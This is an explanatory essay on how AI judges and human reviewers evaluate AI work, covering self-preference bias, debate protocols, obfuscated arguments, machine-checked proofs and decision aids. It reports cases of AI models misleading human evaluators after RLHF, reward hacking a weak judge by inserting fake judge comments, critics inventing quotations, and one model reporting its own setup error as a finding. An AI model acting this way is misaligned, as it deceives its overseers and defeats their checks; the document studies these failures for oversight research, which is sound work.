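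"Bias" here means disagreement with the other models. The same training shapes what a model writes and which answers it scores highly, so it would tend to rate its own answers highly even if its standards were sound. Physicians hadn't finished their blind review when Ansari and colleagues reported their results, so we don't yet know whether GPT-5.6 Sol or the other seven judges were closer to medical opinion.

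*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports a more mixed result from 20 older models. Two reference models scored every answer to 100 everyday requests, and the researchers kept pairs of answers whose scores differed by at most 0.25 out of 10. Each judge then compared its own answer with one rated about equal, in both orders. The researchers counted how often the judge chose its own answer both times, then subtracted how often it chose an arbitrarily picked answer both times when neither answer was its own.

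By this measure, eight models favored their own answers, nine favored others' answers, and three were close to neutral. More capable models weren't reliably fairer. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer 74.1% of the time against a baseline of 43.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own 19.3% of the time against a baseline of 42.2%.

The negative results may partly come from the reference models. If the two reference models overrate Claude's writing style, they will give its answers the same scores as slightly better answers from rivals, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 will be right to prefer the rivals' answers. Three human experts sorted answers by quality and agreed with the automatic "equal" or "unequal" label for 79.8% of pairs, most of which were close calls. This agreement is respectable but leaves room for this kind of error.

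The measured bias fell by 31.5% on average when the more biased judges were asked to compare answers separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then choose the answer that won on a majority of these criteria. This suggests that part of the bias came from judging answers by an overall impression.

In *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, Garg (2026) had models with different trained characters score stories. A judge's character changed its scores, but judges only slightly favored stories from their own model family.

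A preference for AI work isn't always a mistake. Dolan (2026) reports in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* that an AI judge and former journal editors both preferred AI-written reviews of unpublished research papers to reviews by well-paid human experts.

### How selection finds a shortcut

In the earlier theory, senders studied the receiver and designed messages for her. Selecting the outputs a judge likes can lead an AI system to the same messages, even if no person or system tried to deceive.

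Suppose a judge's score for an answer is its true quality plus a bonus for some feature her shortcut rewards, such as length. Quality and bonus vary independently from answer to answer, each on a bell curve, with standard deviations σ_Q and σ_B. If she keeps the highest-scoring of n answers, the winner's expected bonus is

m · σ_B² / √(σ_Q² + σ_B²),

where m is how many standard deviations the best of n draws lies above average (1.42 for eight draws and 2.51 for 100). Its expected quality is the same expression with σ_Q² on top. In this invented example, σ_B is 0.5:

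| Spread of quality (σ_Q) | Number of answers | Winner's quality above average | Best possible | Winner's bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 1.27 | 1.42 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 100 | 2.24 | 2.51 | 0.56 |
| 0.1 | 8 | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.70 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 1.23 |

When the answers differ a lot in quality, the judge does nearly as well as a perfect one. When they are nearly equal, she chooses almost entirely by the bonus, and a longer list raises the winner's bonus without making the winner much better. Near-ties are common in large problems, as they were in the knapsack experiments. The example is too pessimistic when the bonus feature correlates with quality, as length sometimes does.

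Training a system on the judge's verdicts makes it more likely to produce outputs like the winners, whereas choosing among its finished answers leaves it unchanged. After enough rounds of training, the feature appears in nearly everything the system writes, and the judge can no longer avoid it by picking another answer. In the terms of the game, training searches for the signalling scheme that earns the most approval. The search works by trial and error, as it did when Azaria and colleagues tuned a scheme to drivers, and doesn't require a description of the shortcut.

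An ideal receiver would know that the system had learned from her approval and would give less weight to whatever it had learned to supply, as an employer discounts recommendation letters that call everybody excellent. A model judge whose training has ended does not adjust in this way unless somebody retrains it or changes its instructions. It keeps making the same errors in the same direction, and senders benefit from these errors.

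Allouah and colleagues tested a small version of this with shopping agents. A second AI model, shown the page and each product's sales, rewrote one product's description under instructions not to invent features. Between 200 purchases before the change and 200 after it, the product's share rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4, 5.6 with GPT-4.1 and 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The largest gain was 23.6 points, but gains were statistically clear in only six of 24 combinations of product and agent, where about one would be expected by chance. The experiment used a single rewrite, without the repeated selection that training involves. The better descriptions may also have contained useful information, so the gains need not all come from a shortcut.

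### People who judge trained models

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) examined how well people judge a model's work before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains the model to produce outputs that people are likely to approve. After the model was trained this way, human evaluators made more errors in judging its answers to questions and its computer programs, and were more easily convinced by work that was wrong.

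To look for the cause, the researchers also ran an experiment with a different reward. The usual reward only approximates correctness. In this experiment, they rewarded the model for an answer only if it was correct, and for a program only if it passed every test. Correctness went up, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. On the question-answering task, the new reward did not encourage good explanations, so the model's explanations were generally unconvincing and evaluators often said they were unsure.

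The first reward taught the model to persuade people of wrong answers, and the second left them doubting right ones, so approval can differ from correctness in both directions. Because the comparison varied the reward, it supports the view that selection on a flawed signal caused the extra errors. The result is about beliefs, since evaluators only had to decide whether an answer or program was correct. The 2024 models are also far behind current ones, and the effect may now be larger or smaller, because better models make fewer mistakes but the remaining ones may be harder to see.

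In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents invent training methods to reduce ten kinds of bad behavior in models, such as deception. They chose problems that public benchmarks can measure, and they cite an argument by Bowkis and colleagues that automated research can be dangerous where human judgment is too flawed to catch its errors.

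A benchmark is also a judge with weaknesses, and these agents worked by repeatedly raising their scores on it. But the best methods also did well on a benchmark the agents hadn't used, in longer audits of the models' behavior, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Selecting for a judge's verdict can produce real improvement when the verdict matches what people want closely enough. The agents also beat 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each, so avoiding human judges did little harm in this case.

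Many tasks have no such benchmark. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes what human judges face when they grade AI work in full. Two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements that the research group Epoch AI would apply to an employee's work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models in a second round met the full standard either. In a pilot experiment from the first round, GPT-6 Astra set the text limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of runs couldn't return any answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities.

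A reader who checked only whether the conclusion followed from the data might have accepted it. To catch the mistake, she had to ask how the data were produced, and there are many places to ask that in a long report. Suppose a piece of work fails seven of its 20 requirements, and a careful reviewer notices each failure nine times out of ten. She finds all seven less than half the time (0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48). If she must also decide which failures are worth fixing in the time she has, and some fixes undo others, she again has to choose a combination. None of these studies measured how well people or models make that choice when the system that wrote the work also recommends the fixes.

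## Proofs and trials of methods that make the judge's decision easier

A reviewer who can't search a billion subsets of edits may not have to, because someone else can search them and show her a result that is quick to check. How much this helps her depends on how much work she still has to do and whom she has to trust for the parts she doesn't check.

### A rival who shows a better option

In the 10 kg example, the greedy receiver took S because she never compared it with B and C together. A rival who sells B and C only has to show her the pair. She adds two weights and two values, sees that the pair fits and is worth more, and drops S. She doesn't need to trust the rival, because she already knows what B and C are worth.

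*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AI systems in a similar contest, where two of them argue before a human judge about a question or a proposed action. The researcher Beth Barnes described a version on the podcast AXRP (2021) in which two models each propose a destination and then criticize the other's.

A rival also limits what the sender can safely recommend. Suppose the rival earns money by beating the sender's bundle and uses a fast method that always finds a bundle worth at least 99% of the best one. Any recommendation the rival can't beat is then also worth at least 99% of the best one. The sender can still pick whichever bundle in that range suits him, and the receiver has to believe that the rival used such a method and wanted to win.

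The receiver learns less from the rival's silence than from seeing a better bundle. Suppose she thinks there is an even chance that some bundle beats the recommended one, and that the rival finds a better one nine times out of ten when it exists. Silence then lowers the chance that she is missing a better bundle to 1 in 11. If the rival succeeds only half the time, the chance falls only to 1 in 3, and if the sender has paid the rival to keep quiet, she learns nothing from the silence. The rival can correct a bad choice by displaying a better bundle, but no number of displayed bundles proves that there isn't a still better one.

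An advocate can sometimes prove that the receiver's choice is close to the best possible. In the first knapsack example, A weighs 6 kg and is worth 9, while B and C weigh 5 kg each and are worth 7 and 6. If the receiver could cut items into pieces, her best load would be all of A and 4 kg of B, worth 9 + 5.6 = 14.6. Being able to cut items can only help, so no bundle of whole items is worth more than 14.6. If she holds B and C, worth 13, she is at most 1.6 below the best bundle. She can check this limit in a few minutes even with forty items, though it doesn't tell her whether a bundle worth 14 exists.

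All this assumes that the judge can value each option once she sees it. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model on mathematics problems, using the verdicts of a weaker model, the judge, as the reward. When they showed the judge two solutions instead of one, the model learned more quickly to exploit the judge's errors, because the judge preferred solutions for reasons other than correctness. A judge like this needs help working out what each option is worth.

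### Debate, and flaws that nobody can find

Debate is meant to help the judge by narrowing a large disagreement to a small one. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large code change. One AI system writes the change, and another claims that one function returns a wrong value. The first system traces the function step by step, the second objects to one call to a software library, and soon they disagree only about which version of the library is installed. The judge can check that without reading the rest of the code. If each exchange halves the disputed part, twenty exchanges reduce a million steps to one.

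Irving and colleagues proved that a judge with limited computing power can settle very hard questions in this way, but they assumed that the debaters have unlimited computing power. A real critic may not know which half contains the mistake, as the method requires.

Barnes and Christiano ran into this difficulty in 2020 when they tested debate with human debaters and judges. *Debate update* reports that a dishonest debater can often build an argument with a fatal error that is very hard to find, which they call the obfuscated arguments problem. Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody has factored, although fast tests show that it isn't prime. A dishonest debater claims that it has no factors, and splits this into the claims that it has none below some number X and none above it. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false but can't reliably say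 which, because anyone who could always do so could factor the number.

A sender who recommends a bundle can do the same. He splits "nothing beats my bundle" into "nothing that includes item 1 beats it" and "nothing that leaves out item 1 beats it", then keeps splitting each claim in this way. A rival may have good reason to think a better bundle exists and still be unable to say whether it includes item 1.

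Barnes and Christiano didn't expect the factoring example itself to cause trouble, because a judge could learn to distrust arguments of that form. They worried more about physics questions, where they couldn't tell the dishonest arguments from honest ones. The dishonest debater picks a supporting claim that is probably true if his answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if his answer is wrong. He argues for it and repeats the process. Eventually he either is defending something true or has collected enough plausible falsehoods to support his answer.

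Honest arguments can be long and fragile too. In Barnes and Christiano's work, one such argument had about 30 parts when less than half of it was written out. If a judge is 99% sure of each of 30 parts, and her errors are independent, she is only 74% sure that all of them hold. Random checks don't help much. If one step in 1,000 is wrong, checking 50 steps at random misses the error 95% of the time. Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust an argument only if it is small enough for somebody to find a single flaw, or robust enough to be wrong only when it has many flaws.

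### Writing out every step

One response is to write out the whole argument instead of splitting claims, as in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023). The simplest form of the paper's protocol has three steps.

1. One AI system writes out every step of the computation behind its answer, including each point that depends on human judgment.
2. The other system looks for a step that doesn't follow from the earlier ones and names it.
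3. The judge checks only that step.

The proofs show that the honest side can win without doing much more work than it takes to solve the problem, even against an opponent with vastly more computing power. The number of human judgments stays fixed however long the computation is. For example, a person checking a contract would read a small, fixed number of sentences, however long it is. The results also cover human judges who sometimes answer the same question differently.

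This kind of debate can settle some claims that no better bundle exists. Suppose there are forty items, a 10 kg limit, and weights in multiples of 100 g. The sender fills in a table of 4,040 entries, giving the best value for the first item alone, then the first two, and so on, at each of 101 weight limits from zero to 10 kg. Each entry is the larger of the best value without the newest item and that item's value plus the best value the earlier items can give within the remaining weight. If the final entry is wrong, some entry must fail to follow from earlier ones, and a rival who fills in the same table will find it. The receiver then checks only the comparison behind that entry.

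She still depends on a competent rival who wants to win, but the rival only has to redo 4,040 small sums instead of searching a trillion bundles. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) studies protocols with a single prover, which would remove the need for a rival.

The drawback is that the written argument can be very long. If the weights run to fifteen digits, the table is too long for anyone to fill in. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out more generally that an AI system's own reasoning can be short while the version a human could judge is too long for the system to produce. In the code example, the author would have to document every part so thoroughly that the documentation already covered any plausible criticism.

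### Putting probabilities on the parts

Brown-Cohen and colleagues go back to splitting claims but no longer require the critic to find the flaw. One system, the prover, makes the argument, and a second, the estimator, only gives probabilities.

1. The prover states its answer, and the estimator gives the probability that the claim is true.
2. The prover says whether that probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into a few subclaims that together settle it.
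3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how likely they are to be true together.
4. The prover gains if these probabilities imply that it was right about the direction of the error, and loses if they imply the opposite.
5. The prover picks one subclaim, and the two repeat steps 2 to 4 with higher stakes.
6. In the last round, a human judges one small claim, and her verdict takes the place of the estimator's probabilities.

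Suppose a dishonest prover splits a false claim into ten subclaims, of which exactly one is false, and neither side knows which. The estimator can consistently rate the whole claim as false and each subclaim as 90% likely to be true. If the prover picks a subclaim and argues that 90% is too low, it gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, so on average it gains nothing by hiding the flaw.

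The theorem uses a number ρ to measure how fragile an argument is. If each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε. Suppose two-thirds of studies find that a drug works. Flaws in a quarter of the positive studies would be needed to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4.

With d levels of splitting, an honest prover who can answer every subclaim, and whose argument is stable in this sense, earns on average at least

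1/ρ^(d+1)

against any estimator. Against any given prover, honest or not, there is an estimator that needs only moderately more computation and holds the prover's average earnings to at most

(share of questions the prover answers correctly)/ρ^(d+1) + η,

where η is a margin of error. A prover whose earnings stay near the honest level must therefore be giving mostly correct answers. If it has no stable argument, the protocol turns down its claim even when the claim is true.

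"Moderately more" can still mean a lot of work. The bound on the estimator's work grows with 2^(3q)/η², where q is the number of subclaims per split. Ten subclaims contribute a factor of about a billion. With ρ = 4 and five levels, the honest payoff is 1/4,096. If η is a tenth of that, 1/η² contributes another factor of about 1.7 billion. These are upper bounds, and a trained model might need far less, but so far the theorem is better evidence that the approach can work in principle than that it is practical. A July 2026 revision fixes an error in the main theorem of an earlier version, whose definition of stability didn't work.

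The protocol is poorly suited to the claim that no bundle beats the recommended one. A single better bundle disproves that claim, so every split into two halves has ρ = 2, and it takes about 40 splits to get from a trillion bundles down to one. The honest payoff is then about one in two trillion, and the receiver does no less work than in a full search. The theorem also covers only questions where both "yes" and "no" have reasonably short proofs, and "no better bundle exists" generally isn't known to have a short proof.

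### Trials with human and model judges

In a 2024 trial, Khan and colleagues found that debate helped judges when the debaters could see a text that the judge couldn't. In another trial that year, Kenton and colleagues found that when nothing was hidden from the judge, debate had no consistent benefit over letting the judge answer directly.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested 507 people on little-known scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft. About half started with a false general belief about their topic. Each participant chose between two statements, read an exchange and chose again. In the debates, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each argued for one statement over three turns of up to 100 words. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, one copy argued for one statement,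 right or wrong, and answered the participant's questions.

| Method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, one judge | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, group vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Debate, group vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

All three gains from debate are statistically significant, but the single-judge result is weaker than it looks. Those judges happened to start well below chance, so they had more room to improve than the consultancy group. The percentages correspond to 53 correct answers from 92 people, and people tossing coins would do at least that well about 9% of the time. Voting looks more promising, though Carro and colleagues calculated the votes from judgments they had already collected. Letting groups discuss the debate afterwards produced no further gain.

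Debate had mixed results with model judges in the same study. When the researchers gave the judges no prior belief, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop could be due to chance. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, suggest why results vary so much. A strong model answered 976 programming problems or 120 logic puzzles, a critic agreed or disagreed with each answer, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. The judge's score averaged how well it identified correct and incorrect answers. Adding the critic raised this score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings of models, compared with hearing only the answer's author, and made no difference in the other two. In the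 three pairings that improved, the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge mostly summarized what the critic said. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but the explanation is sensible. Rebuttals after the first critique added no measurable benefit.

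Kenton and colleagues tested debate during training, when a system can adapt to the judge's weaknesses. They trained a model from the Gemini 2.5 Flash family on competition-style mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. In the baseline, the judge saw only the solution. The model soon learned to insert comments written as if by the judge or a critic, and 60% of the way through training nearly every solution had them. The judge's approval kept rising while the share of correct answers fell.

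In the debate version, the same model also learned to act as a critic and earned a reward when the judge rejected a solution. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% in the baseline and 77.3% when the reward came from the true answers. Accuracy also stayed near its peak as training continued, which is more useful because developers without an answer key can't tell when the peak has passed and they should stop.

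In early runs without a word limit, the critics wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favored length. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain subtle errors. When the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its replies to fifty words, critics invented quotations and the judge often believed them. Letting the solver reply to the critique offset most of that weakness. Extra rounds may therefore matter for a weak judge during training, even if they add nothing to a one-off verdict.

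The judges in these trials all decided whether an answer or statement was true, so the trials concern beliefs. No judge had to choose a combination while rival systems proposed better ones.

### Machine-checked proofs

A judge who receives a formal proof doesn't need an opponent. Lean is a programming language in which people and AI systems write proofs that a computer can check. *Lecture 14* (Freer and Subramanian, 2026) describes its design as a small trusted program, the kernel, that checks proofs from untrusted sources. The check doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or how persuasive it sounds.

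Checking a proof by machine can save a lot of reading. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that Claude wrote a complete proof of the theorem in 11 days. The proof has 13 million lines of Lean and 29,500 intermediate theorems, but its final statement takes only a few lines. *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?* (Asher, 2026) found that some intermediate results differ from those in the papers they cite. These differences matter to someone who wants to reuse those results, but not to a reader who only wants to know whether the theorem is true.

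The statement is harder to judge when it is less familiar. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, a leading way to protect data from future quantum computers. *Anthropic's Claude Found a Theoretical Crack in Post-Quantum Encryption* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude found the results and that AI models wrote Lean proofs of 132 main theorems. The main result is a quantum attack on certain structured lattices, the type used in the US encryption standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA.

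A company might have to decide whether to keep using ML-KEM. According to the theorem, for a fixed number of structured blocks, the number of operations the attack needs grows roughly like n^(log n), where n is the size of each block. This is much slower growth than cryptographers had expected. But the two standards keep n at 256 and add blocks to increase security. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of cryptographers, estimates that even against the smallest versions the attack would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations, which makes it much slower than existing attacks.

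The proof is correct, and the company's best action hasn't changed. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, advises companies already using the standards to do nothing for now, and CIRG recommends continuing the move to post-quantum systems, at the highest security level each application can support. The proof would be just as valid if the attack were practical, so neither recommendation follows from the Lean check, and the company needed experts to explain what the theorem established.

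Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor, in *A Beginner’s Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean*, warn that a certificate "does not say that the statement means what you think it means". Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, a collection of AI-written formal proofs, also tells users that people still need to check whether the formal statements match the originals. Running a test can sometimes avoid this problem. Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) points out that anyone can check an attack that finishes in a few hours by running the code and seeing whether it recovers the keys. A theorem about a modest speedup of an attack cannot be tested this way, so experts have to read how it is stated.

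Most AI work comes without a formal proof. When OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, about 45% came with Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Three of the papers without Lean code have since been withdrawn because of a sign error.

A formal proof can show a receiver choosing a bundle that no better one exists, which displaying a bundle can't do. Some knapsack problems may have no proof of manageable length, but a computer could produce one for many everyday cases. The receiver would then only have to check that the weights, values and limit in the statement being proved match her own. This check is needed because a sender who understates what B is worth to her can supply a valid proof that S is the best choice.

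### Making the decision itself smaller

The remaining option is to give the receiver an easier problem. Few trials test this directly with judges of AI work, so this section uses invented examples.

Choosing the best bundle from a shortlist of five takes four comparisons. However, the best bundle overall may not be on the list, and whoever draws it up decides which bundles she never sees. As with a single recommendation, she can protect herself by also considering the best bundle she found on her own.

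Staged choices keep every option but split up the work. A reviewer with 30 edits could handle them in three groups of ten, which means at most 3 × 1,024 = 3,072 combinations instead of about a billion. She still finds the best set if no edit conflicts with one in another group. But if an edit in the first group conflicts with three better ones in the third, approving it rules out those three before she sees them. An author who wants that edit accepted can put it in the first group, without saying anything false.

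The wording of a stage also matters. Suppose the receiver with the 10 kg bag knows that S is worth 12 and that B and C are worth 7 each. If asked which item she wants first, she picks S and ends up with 12. If asked whether she wants one heavy item or two lighter ones, she picks B and C and gets 14. Camara's work on bracketing suggests that, when setting stages, parts that affect many others should be settled by comparing the best plan that could follow each choice. This requires knowing which parts interact, and often only the system that wrote the edits has that information.

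Breaking material into smaller parts doesn't always help the judge. When Kenton and colleagues asked their model to write its solutions in short numbered steps, accuracy peaked lower than in the baseline and then fell quickly, perhaps because the format made the mathematics harder for the model.

A decision aid gives the receiver a judgment about the options without changing them. The single critique that Elasky and colleagues tested is an example that needs few resources. They recommend checking in advance that the critic is better than the judge and that the judge will verify the critique. Aids can fail because receivers ignore them, as employees did in the Oregon health-plan trial, or believe them too easily, as the weakened judge did with invented quotations. The supplier of an aid also becomes a sender who chooses what to point out.

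A stronger solver does the whole search. An ordinary computer can find the best bundle from forty items in most everyday cases, and a receiver who used one would not have taken S. But she has to put her preferences into numbers first, and the answer is best only for those numbers. If an item's value depends on what else is in the bundle, she has 780 pairs to consider for forty items. Most people would accept the software's defaults, which gives its maker a great deal of influence over the result.

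The solver's maker can also favor one of several nearly equal bundles, and the receiver would be unlikely to notice. A second solver from a company with different interests is a reasonable defense. If the two solvers return different bundles, she can take the more valuable one, or follow her own taste if they are equal in value.
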